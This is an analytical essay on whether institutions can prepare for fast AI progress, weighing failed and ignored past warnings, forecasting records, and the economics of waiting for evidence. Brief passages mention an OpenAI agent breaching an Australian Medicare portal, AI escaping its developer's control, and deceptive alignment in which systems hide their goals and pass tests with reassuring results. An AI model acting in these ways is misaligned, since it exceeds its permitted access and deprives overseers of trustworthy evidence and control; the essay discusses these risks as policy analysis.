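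Institutions may make riskier decisions when they have less time. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban Missile Crisis, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks". A crisis compressed into 31 hours would have given them little more time than that. Peacetime procedures can be even harder to speed up. In 2020, an American advisory committee met to consider the first COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a rule requiring at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings may have contributed to the delay.

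The thought experiment shows what acceleration would do to institutions, but whether acceleration will happen depends on a separate forecast about AI doing research. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slower progress in fields that rely on expensive or lengthy experiments, and they think AI advisers could help people make better decisions. The long delays before firms adopt new technologies would also give institutions more time. The compressed century is therefore a better guide to military and political crises, where a few people must respond quickly, than to changes in ordinary workplaces.

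### Institutions and AI in 2026

In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. OpenAI noticed the problem before the public was exposed to it, but only because it had already written the standards and built the tests. The case therefore counts against the premise that institutions cope without preparation. It also depended on a company choosing to enforce its own rules at its own expense.

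Governments can also act quickly. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July. Lawfare (October 2026) describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions*, an article on how the Trump administration controls the release of AI models. Whether or not the order was wise, a doubter can reasonably cite it as evidence that governments don't always take years to respond. The department could move that fast because it already had the legal power and because Anthropic had announced the product publicly.

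*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June, but the government was not told until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". The limited damage supports the view that institutions can absorb such events. The delay is more worrying, because if a dangerous skill doubles every four months, it grows by about two-thirds in three. A government can't use that time to prepare if it hasn't been told about the first incident.

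Officials could probably improvise more in some types of crisis than in others. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 capabilities that a government might need, such as shutting down a dangerous AI system or coordinating with other countries, and judged that all but one would usually need advance preparation. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis, but some scenarios where people lose control of AI required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no realistic substitute for any of them. These are preliminary judgements by a small research team, which has yet to rate another 52 capabilities. If they are roughly right, a doubter can rely on existing institutions more for an AI-assisted cyberattack than for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

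## The claim that past warnings were wrong

People who expect institutions to cope often add that experts have predicted many disasters that never came. Bryan Caplan made a general argument from that record in an Econlib post (2006). He doubted all predictions of disaster, including global warming, overpopulation, avian flu and nuclear proliferation, though he admitted that he didn't have time to study each one. His main reason was that humanity is still here. He argued that people would be extinct or back in the Stone Age unless such fears almost always failed to come true, since nobody gets lucky a million times in a row. He concluded that true disasters must be extremely rare, and that disasters are usually milder than people predict.

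Caplan expected critics to say that modern conditions are too new for the past to be a guide. He replied that people could have said the same when farming replaced hunting and when industry replaced farming, and would have been wrong each time.

Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risks, answered in the comments that these were changes in social conditions. He asked why surviving them should reassure anyone about technologies that had never existed before, such as nuclear weapons, engineered plagues and AI. The distinction is a little unfair, because industrialisation changed technology too, but steam engines could not destroy a city in a second.

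Shulman also pointed out that disasters short of extinction are fairly common. By his figures, the influenza of 1918–19 killed 5 per cent of the world's population, and the Black Death killed as much as a third of Europe's. The Black Death fits Caplan's record of survival because Europe survived it, even though it was severe. That record therefore supports only the claim that disasters rarely end civilisation. To show that they are usually milder than predicted, Caplan would have to compare predictions with outcomes, and his post doesn't do that.

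Shulman also denied that doubt justified inaction. He wrote that even a 5 per cent chance of a pandemic like that of 1918 would justify the existing measures against avian flu, especially since better vaccine production would help against other viruses. The avian flu of 2006 didn't cause the pandemic people feared, but a coronavirus caused one in 2020.

When Caplan restated his argument at Econlib in 2016, a commenter pointed out that nobody had the technology to wipe out humanity or throw it back to the Stone Age until about ten generations ago, so only the last five of the million lucky escapes needed any luck. By the same arithmetic as for Bostrom's urn, a million safe trials would put the risk in each below about 3 in a million, but five would put it only below 45 per cent. The commenter didn't mean five literally, but the record is much shorter than Caplan assumed.

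In the same post, Caplan proposed checking how long people have been raising the alarm about a subject. He argued that a long history of alarm shows people are prone to panic about it, and that he would worry more about industrialisation if everyone had thought it was fine until ten years ago. This test would have misled people about atomic weapons. Soddy warned of atomic explosives in 1903, so a follower of Caplan's rule could have dismissed the fear of an atomic bomb in 1939 because the alarm was already 36 years old. People sometimes worry early because they have correctly seen where a technology could lead.

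### Warnings that failed and warnings that people ignored

Some famous warnings proved badly wrong. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to American scientists, the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that the nuclear powers would run a limited risk if they restricted their weapons, starting with an end to tests. If they didn't, China and several other states would have bombs within six years. "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," he said, and he called this a certainty.

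China tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, but none went off in war or by accident between Snow's forecast and 1970, or for decades afterwards. Snow could have argued that the condition he set was partly met, since the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to test only underground. But the arms race continued, so the partial test ban is a weak excuse for the failure of a forecast he had called certain.

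Paul and Anne Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over". It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* (2018) attributes the forecast's failure largely to the green revolution, a large rise in farm yields. The Ehrlichs had assumed that agriculture would improve too slowly to feed a growing population.

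Other warnings were only partly wrong. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, warned Parliament of a coming war in which "European civilisation is wiped out, as it will be", above all by air power. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* cites the speech as an early example in its history of predictions of technological doom, from the bomber to AI. Air forces did destroy whole cities in the Second World War. But the war killed about 7 per cent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War of the seventeenth century, and bullets and artillery shells caused most of the deaths.

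People have also taken many dangers too lightly. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten names tobacco, lead in petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and the tension in Europe before the First World War. People gave clear warnings about some of these. In 1925 the American physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed. Refiners went on adding lead for decades, and it poisoned large numbers of children. The engineers who wanted to delay the *Challenger* launch were also right.

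### How much a failed warning should count

A failed warning is evidence against the person who gave it, but how strong that evidence is depends on how probable they said the disaster was. Take a series of steps, such as successive shipments of new weapons to a country at war, each of which might set off a catastrophe. One theory puts the danger at q per step, while the rival theory holds that there is none. Someone who starts by finding them equally likely, and then sees n safe steps, should give the theory of danger a probability of

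(1 − q)ⁿ / [(1 − q)ⁿ + 1].

| Danger per step according to the theory | Belief in the theory after 3 safe steps | After 10 safe steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.1% |

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander discusses the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine more advanced arms. After three new weapons had arrived without a nuclear response, commentators declared the fear refuted. But someone who had feared a 2 per cent chance each time would have expected three safe deliveries, and should hardly change their mind. If they had begun evenly split between that theory and no risk at all, their belief in the 2 per cent theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. It would take 103 safe deliveries to reduce that belief as far as three would reduce belief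 in a 50 per cent chance each time.

Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the next step is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each step carries a 2 per cent risk or no risk. Their estimate of the risk of the next step starts at 1 per cent and falls to 0.97 per cent after three safe steps, so almost any preparation that was worthwhile before still is. If the two possibilities were a 50 per cent risk and no risk, the estimate would fall from 25 per cent to 5.6 per cent, which could easily change the decision.

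Applying this method to Snow's forecast shows that its failure discredits his confidence but gives little reason to think nuclear weapons are safe. Snow was certain that a bomb would go off within ten years, and he was wrong. But suppose a more cautious theory had put the risk at 2 per cent a year, and that we had thought it 50 per cent likely to be true. Ten years without an explosion would have lowered that figure only to 45 per cent, and even 65 years would have left it at 21 per cent.

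People who give warnings often avoid stating probabilities, which makes their warnings hard to score. Before counting a warning as a failure, doubters should therefore ask how likely the warner said the disaster was. But someone who speaks as though disaster is probable, and explains afterwards that they meant 2 per cent, shouldn't be judged by the smaller figure.

### The patient who kept raising the dose

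Alexander's main example is a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient then calls the doctor a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

This differs from the weapons case because each dose is more dangerous than the last. Suppose the doctor first thinks there is an even chance that the drug is harmless at every dose up to 1,000 milligrams, and that if it isn't, the smallest fatal dose is equally likely to be any of the four doses the patient will try. The doctor's beliefs should then change as follows.

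| Point in the story | Chance that the drug is fatal at 1,000 mg or less | Chance that the next dose kills |
|---|---|---|
| Before taking 100 mg | 50% | 12.5% |
| After surviving 100 mg | 43% | 14% |
| After surviving 250 mg | 33% | 17% |
| After surviving 500 mg | 20% | 20% |

The patient is right that every safe dose is evidence that the drug is harmless, and the doctor should worry less about the drug overall. But each new dose is more dangerous than the last, because if a fatal dose exists, there are fewer amounts left that it could be. So the doctor has more reason to object to the 1,000 milligrams than to the first 100, despite having been wrong three times.

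The result depends on two assumptions, that the danger grows with each step and that the patient will keep increasing the dose. Alexander accepts that it depends on the first. He imagines a "Penny Panic", who says before every election that a Republican victory will end American democracy. That outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should reduce her credibility, quickly if she put the chance at 98 per cent and slowly if she put it at 2 per cent.

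Alexander thinks AI is like the drug. Critics of a Californian bill on AI safety testing complained that people worried about AI had objected to models trained with 10²³ operations, then 10²⁴, and were now objecting to 10²⁵. He replied that AI will presumably become able to help terrorists or hack important systems at some point, so it makes sense to keep checking whether it has. This is persuasive for hacking, where newer models have broken into networks that older ones could not. It is less persuasive for an AI that turns on its makers, because a doubter may deny that greater ability makes this more likely. The doubter would then have to argue that AI is like Penny's elections.

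### Coffee, halibut and hand-picked cases

In his essay on coffee, Alexander rejects the cruder argument that AI will be safe because people once feared coffee and it turned out to be safe. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a kind of fish because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish. A single false alarm shows only that some warnings are wrong, which everyone already knew.

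Alexander then admits that he had liked an argument with the same fault. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, often recalls that Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a useful warning against overconfidence. But people have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. Rutherford's mistake, like Millikan's, can't show that people who call something impossible are usually wrong.

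Alexander considers whether such stories might at least remind readers of a pattern. Coffee might bring to mind the panics over marijuana and video games, and so suggest that alarm is usually misplaced, but lead and tobacco suggest the reverse. To know which pattern to trust, someone would have to show whether false alarms outnumber ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anybody has. He adds that a failed warning would be weak evidence about warnings in general even if it were selected at random, and is worth almost nothing if a sceptic went looking for it.

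Alexander's reasoning is sound, and it also applies to his own list of ignored dangers, which he chose to make a point too. The coffee story isn't a clear false alarm, because he mentions in a footnote that kings feared people might plot revolution in coffee houses, and people did.

The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) is a good example of hand-picking. It includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence in three to eight years. The site sorts predictions into those that have failed and those still open, and has no category for any that came true, so readers can't tell from it how often AI researchers are right.

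The record of AI forecasts also depends on which forecasts are counted. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026, five of its twelve predictions had been settled, and only one of those, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored surveys and forecasting panels against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had expected too little. Both findings can be correct, because bold claims attract attention and most survey respondents are more cautious.

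### Choosing a reference class

Even a complete list of past warnings would not show which ones resemble the current warning. Alexander points out that predictions of mass death have a better record than predictions that the whole world will end, since plagues and world wars have happened. The record also depends on the period considered. Another commenter on Caplan's 2016 post observed that asteroid impacts and massive volcanic eruptions have been very rare in written history but fairly frequent over geological time.

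The same warning can be judged right or wrong depending on how severe a disaster must be to count. Baldwin was wrong if the test is whether he foresaw the end of European civilisation, but largely right if the test is whether he foresaw that aircraft would destroy cities in a war that overturned Europe's political order. The second outcome is enough to make a scenario destabilising, so Caplan's record of survival does not show that past warnings of destabilisation were wrong.

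Doubters sometimes count predictions that nobody made among the past warnings that failed. The venture capitalist Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity was once considered the end of the world. Victorian doctors did worry that the motion of trains might drive passengers mad, but that was a fear for the passengers, not for the world. The history in Palladium, a much more careful sceptical source, finds no popular fear before the First World War that technology would destroy civilisation. That leaves about a century of such fears, with only a handful of independent cases.

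Palladium concludes from these cases that many stories of technological doom become popular despite large gaps in the argument, because the public has a strong appetite for them. Often the writer jumps from saying that something is possible to saying that it will happen soon. The essay accepts that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918 and that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits. It advises readers to wait for a complete argument before they believe in an apocalypse. That standard is sensible for belief but much too high for preparation, since a plan may be worth making even if the predicted disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and nobody needs a complete argument to justify an estimate that low.

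A list of past warnings cannot include any that came true and left nobody to record them. Tegmark and Bostrom found this gap in the safety case for the Brookhaven accelerator. Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg call the tendency to underestimate such risks the anthropic shadow. A critic commenting on the Cold Button Issues essay about failed apocalypses compared this to tossing a biased coin hundreds of times, with a tile that may turn from blue to red whenever the coin lands heads. People who end up with a blue tile will on average have seen fewer heads than the coin's bias implies. But their best estimate of that bias is still the share of heads they saw, and the colour of the tile adds no information. By the same reasoning, once people have taken account of their history, their existence adds no information either. The essayist replied that a person can see a red tile but nobody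 can observe their own extinction. The dispute is unresolved, but it affects only predictions of events that would leave no observers. Plenty of people would have survived to see Snow's bombs or the Ehrlichs' famine, so it gives no reason to discount the failure of those forecasts.

### Warnings that people acted on

A commenter on Caplan's 2006 post suggested that people may have survived because they worried and did something about it. If so, some of the warnings Caplan counts as wrong were correct. Writers on emergency planning call this the preparedness paradox, in which successful preparation looks like a waste because nothing happens. Another commenter asked why he should worry if other people would always do it for him. But if safety depends on other people worrying, it would end once they accepted Caplan's argument.

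Anyone who issues a false alarm can use the paradox as an excuse, so each case needs evidence that someone acted on the warning and that the action was capable of preventing the harm. *Ehrlich and the Collapse of Civilization* rightly says that the green revolution came from deliberate work on the limits of food production. That work vindicates people who thought famine was a problem they could solve, but not the Ehrlichs, who had written that no crash programme would help. Palladium counts pollution among the predicted disasters that never happened, but also reports that most wealthy countries required industry to clean up in the 1970s. The pollution warnings therefore shouldn't be grouped with the coffee panic.

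The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known disputed case. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many systems would read 2000 as 1900 and might miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. The consultancy Gartner estimated that fixing this would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January. One of the worst failures was in Sheffield, where a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them the wrong risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

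The quiet New Year of 2000 is consistent both with a successful repair of the Y2K bug and with an exaggerated threat. One way to tell the two apart is to look at countries that did little. Italy, Russia and South Korea had prepared much less thoroughly than the United States or Britain, but they didn't suffer noticeably more. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin argued from this comparison, and from the experience of schools and small firms that had done almost nothing, that much of the spending was unnecessary. In his view, many organisations could have waited for minor systems to fail and then repaired them.

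The comparison has weaknesses. Countries that started late tended to rely less on old, custom-built software. They also benefited from others' spending, because they could install corrected products that suppliers had already developed for American and British customers. These points best justify the early repairs to shared software and essential systems, such as those of banks and telephone companies, but do little to justify checking every office machine. The fault was real and somebody had to fix it, but the world probably spent far more than it needed to.

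Ozone is a clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while the damage was still a prediction. Researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production.

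In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman at NASA simulated a "world avoided", in which there was no treaty and production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2020 the simulated planet had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67 per cent. The ultraviolet light that burns skin more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

This simulation surely exaggerates what the treaty achieved, because people would have cut production once the damage became severe. But it rests on chemistry that scientists had checked against measurements of the real atmosphere, and the treaty directly removed the cause of the damage. The evidence therefore suggests that inaction on ozone would have been disastrous. This makes ozone a better case for preparation than the year 2000 problem, where the available comparison suggests that much of the effort achieved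 little.

Neither case closely matches a scenario that nobody has seen begin. Everyone knew when the computers might fail, and governments adopted the strongest controls on CFCs only after the hole had appeared. The 1978 ban is a better precedent for acting under doubt, but it was possible partly because manufacturers had other ways to make spray cans work.

### The record of the doubters

If failed warnings count against the people who gave them, failed reassurances should count against doubters too. The 2022 tournament that collected superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk also asked questions about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7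 per cent, while experts gave them 24.6 per cent.

| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

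These results can be treated like the safe steps above. The Olympiad result was 3.7 times as likely on the experts' view as on the superforecasters', so a person who had trusted both equally should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. All four results together would raise the odds to about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them, so the right figure is between these two figures. The experts also did poorly, since they gave each of these outcomes less than an even chance.

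Doubt was more justified in the rest of the tournament. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 600,000. The actual figure was 10,000. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change is Caplan's method, and it worked well on most subjects but badly on AI capabilities.

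The superforecasters were wrong about AI's progress, but that doesn't prove they were wrong about its dangers, because someone can underestimate a technology and still be right that people will manage it. The institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the near-term questions and how high they estimated the long-term risks to be.

More recent forecasts erred in the same direction. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted something similar, and Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". But Todd also found that most forecasters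 were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Doubters who said AI would barely affect the economy by 2026 have a much better record than those who said AI would stop improving.

People who issue warnings about AI have made errors too. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. In July they raised this to about 75 per cent. A critic can fairly call that a miss, but it was small compared with the claim. The scenario placed the leap to superintelligence in 2027, and at 65 per cent of the original pace it would happen between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. A government that needs five years to prepare would gain little from the delay.

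Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and use simple tools. In October 2025, superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, a running contest between AI models and human forecasters, though its organisers projected that the models would draw level around late 2026. A draw would not refute the prediction, because a model would have to do clearly better than a skilled team. The prediction remains open until one does, and economic forecasts that doubters got right can't settle it.

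Several forecasters shortened their AI timelines in November 2026. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on experts who had done so, including the forecasting group Sentinel, which moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, wrote that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

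Patel revised his date because, in two years, AI had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving a Millennium Prize problem. He attributes this mostly to AI working persistently on well-defined questions and combining ideas from different fields. He thinks AI research requires exactly this way of working, because companies want methods that work and care little about theory for its own sake. He concedes that AI has shown little ability to ask profound new questions in mathematics, but argues that AI companies don't need that ability.

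The converts did not change their minds independently. Patel relied on METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, as did Lifland and colleagues when they shortened their forecast three days earlier. Patel also thanks Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, for working on the essay with him. A doubter should weigh the METR estimate and the results in mathematics once each, regardless of how many people they convinced.

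The researcher Ege Erdil, a prominent doubter, has not moved nearly as far. He debated *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, later that month. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that AI improving itself will surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts that chance above 50 per cent. But the two agreed that the difference between their probabilities was not huge, and that society needs a workable plan at either figure.

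## Whether to wait for clearer evidence

A doubter can accept that society may need a plan and still prefer to make it later. Waiting is justified if a later decision would be better by enough to make up for anything people lose in the meantime, even if the upheaval is likely.

There is a good case for waiting, because evidence usually improves. *Should we beware of the Precautionary Principle?* (2001) argues that people who expect to learn more about a risk can prevent it more effectively if they learn first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out research priorities for a company developing the most advanced AI, similarly argues that safeguards are much easier to design once engineers know how a dangerous capability will arise, and that those based on little evidence are more likely to backfire.

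Early plans also become outdated. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* compares a world where AI transforms society in 2028 with one where this happens in 2035. By 2035 the United States would be two presidential terms further on, a financial crash might have ruined today's leading AI companies, and the technology itself might work differently. A plan built around current companies and officials would then be of little use.

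Another reason to wait is to avoid wasting money. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* observes that firms usually can't recover what they have invested, but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. A government that builds a vaccine factory for the wrong disease can't get its money back either.

### Option value

Economists have a measure for the benefit of postponing an irreversible decision. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for choices about natural areas. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. The government knows the value of the crops but not of the forest, which might contain valuable genetic information.

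Suppose that clearing the forest now would yield 100. If the government preserves it, there is a 40 per cent chance that it will prove to be worth 200 and a 60 per cent chance that it will prove to be worth 20, for an average of 92. A government that had to commit itself today should clear the forest. But suppose it can wait for a survey, and that clearing the forest afterwards would still yield 80. It would then keep a forest worth 200 and clear one worth 20, so waiting is worth

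0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 80 = 128.

The option value is 28, the gain over the better of the two immediate commitments.

This gain comes entirely from the survey. If the government learned nothing while it waited, the best it could do afterwards would be to keep the forest for an average of 92, which is worse than clearing it today. As the OECD puts it, delay gains nothing if people cannot resolve their ignorance. So doubters can't justify waiting as a way to find out more if they believe that nobody can ever predict a technology's effects.

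Option value also doesn't always favour inaction. The OECD points out that people can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions, but they can't reverse global warming either. Postponing action keeps open the choice of how to spend the money but closes off some chances to prevent the damage. The same is true of a dangerous technology, so the forest example can support pausing AI development as easily as postponing its regulation.

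In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied how the prospect of learning more about a risk should affect prevention today. In their model, people consume a product that may be toxic, and the damage depends on their total consumption over time, as with asbestos. They compared a society that expects scientists to find out how toxic the product is with one that faces the same risk but expects to learn nothing. The society that expects to learn has a reason to cut back less now, because it can adjust once it knows the answer. But it also has a reason to cut back more, because consuming more now would leave it facing a larger risk later.

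Which reason is stronger depends on people's attitudes to risk. If v(c) is the value people get from consuming an amount c, economists measure their risk aversion by −v″/v′. They measure prudence, the tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier, by −v‴/v″. In the model, the prospect of learning justifies more prevention now only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. Gollier and colleagues call this condition restrictive but plausible. For one standard family of functions, it holds only if an index called relative risk aversion is below 1, and American federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use a value of 1.4. With that family and that value, the prospect of learning is a reason for less prevention now, which supports the doubter's position.

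That result doesn't imply that the best amount of prevention is zero. A society that should cut back slightly less because research is under way may still need to cut back a lot. In the model, people can reduce their consumption as soon as they learn the truth, whereas many defences against a new technology take years to build.

### A worked example

The cost-loss rule compares preparing with doing nothing, but it can also compare preparing now with preparing later. Suppose a scenario has a 10 per cent chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100. Preparing now costs 4 and removes 60 per cent of the loss. A government that waits for a sure signal pays the 4 only if the signal comes, but by then it has time to remove only 20 per cent of the loss.

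| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 10% × 100 | 10 |
| Prepare now | 4 + 10% × 40 | 8 |
| Wait for a sure signal, then prepare | 10% × (4 + 80) | 8.4 |
| Pay 1 now to make late preparation work better | 1 + 10% × (4 + 50) | 6.4 |

Waiting costs slightly more than preparing now, even though a government that waits has a 90 per cent chance of spending nothing. Waiting would be cheaper if late preparation removed more than 24 per cent of the loss. The best policy is to pay 1 now for things such as plans and trained staff, so that spending 4 after the signal removes half the loss.

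That small early payment also makes sense for many people who think the scenario less likely. At a probability of 5 per cent, preparing fully now costs 6 and waiting costs 4.2, but paying 1 first brings the total cost down to 3.7. Waiting without doing anything is best only if the probability is below about 3.3 per cent, and preparing fully now is best if it is above about 21 per cent.

Real signals are never certain. With these figures, the government would do better to prepare fully now than to pay 1 and rely on the signal if the harm came without warning in more than about 35 per cent of the cases where the scenario occurred. It could tolerate a higher rate of false alarms, each of which would cost it 4. They would change the decision only if the chance of a false alarm, when the scenario was not coming, was above about 44 per cent.

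How much late preparation can achieve depends on its lead time, the time between deciding to start it and having it work. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build and clear evidence of the disease comes two years before the outbreak, the factory will open a year too late for the start of it. Forethought thinks clear evidence about AI will come very late, because people are unlikely to resolve their uncertainty until the events are already happening, when only blunt responses remain. It compares ministers who choose whichever forecast suits them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

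Forethought may be too pessimistic about warnings. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* finds that AI capabilities do not usually make large jumps as long as the resources going into them grow steadily, although progress may speed up. Developers could then see some dangers approaching. A few months' notice would be enough to add monitoring to an AI model, but far too little to replace a country's hospital computer systems.

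### The evidence dilemma

Governments must make this choice about AI without knowing the figures in the table. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "evidence dilemma". According to the definition quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that outsiders have limited access to evidence about the most capable systems, and that evidence about new risks and remedies often emerges slowly while the technology changes quickly.

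The dilemma is hardest for scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Experts disagree sharply about how likely these are, but if the risk is substantial, reducing it will take a lot of technical research and new capacity to test and govern AI. The 2025 edition concludes that waiting for the risk to become clear might not leave time for this work, at least if progress is extremely rapid and "deceptive alignment" is common, meaning that AI systems often appear to share their developers' goals while concealing different ones. Waiting would also be less informative if such systems were common, because they could produce reassuring test results.

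Demanding strong evidence can also be a delaying tactic. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped protect industry interests. They argue that AI regulation should first aim to make risks easier to identify and study, and they list 15 ways to do so.

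This history doesn't show that everyone who asks for more evidence is insincere. But given this history, it seems fair to ask people who want to wait whether they support gathering that evidence. If they oppose testing AI systems or making companies disclose the results, they want to delay a decision until there is more evidence while opposing ways to get it.

### Which preparations can wait

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an extreme form of waiting, in which people work only on aligning AI and leave every other problem to the superintelligent AI that follows. They accept this reasoning in some cases. If AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, paying more people to search by hand has limited benefit. Nanotechnology will probably arrive late in any burst of progress, so most preparation for it can wait too, though they want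 a few people to develop expertise in it now.

Waiting is a mistake when a problem will arrive before the more capable AI that could help solve it. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power in a country. The group would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use that AI to remove them.

Waiting is also a mistake when the opportunity to act will soon pass. Negotiating treaties and training people take years, so the work may have to start long before anyone needs the results. Early rules can also set lasting precedents. The Outer Space Treaty has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons that could affect how many armed drones they build later.

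Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the power and resources from superintelligence over a one-in-five chance of getting everything. Once one of them had superintelligence, that country would have no reason to share.

These are good reasons to start early on treaties and training, but a treaty that lasts 60 years also preserves its drafters' mistakes for that long. When evidence is poor, governments should therefore prefer early agreements with a review date.

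Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully plan very far ahead. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they compare the present with the dawn of the Industrial Revolution. It was worth thinking then about how to prepare for an industrial world, they say, but trying to predict electricity or computers "would have been futile". They therefore plan for a world in which AI is far more advanced than it is today but still an ordinary technology. If that world arrives, they expect the people living in it to be better able to prepare for whatever comes next.

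The AI Futures Project replies that people often regret this kind of delay. It gives the examples of climate change, the American federal debt, antibiotic resistance and unaffordable housing, which would all be easier to deal with if earlier generations had acted. Narayanan and Kapoor have not given a date, but the group guesses from the comparison with electricity that they have a gap of 50 to 100 years in mind. It accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but argues that some basic precautions would still be worthwhile because today's children would face the crisis.

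Most of these examples are weak, because people could see that borrowing increases debt without predicting an unknown technology, and a city that has built too few houses can still build more. Antibiotics are a better example because, as with the toxic product in Gollier and colleagues' model, the harm builds up with use, and cutting back later may not undo it.

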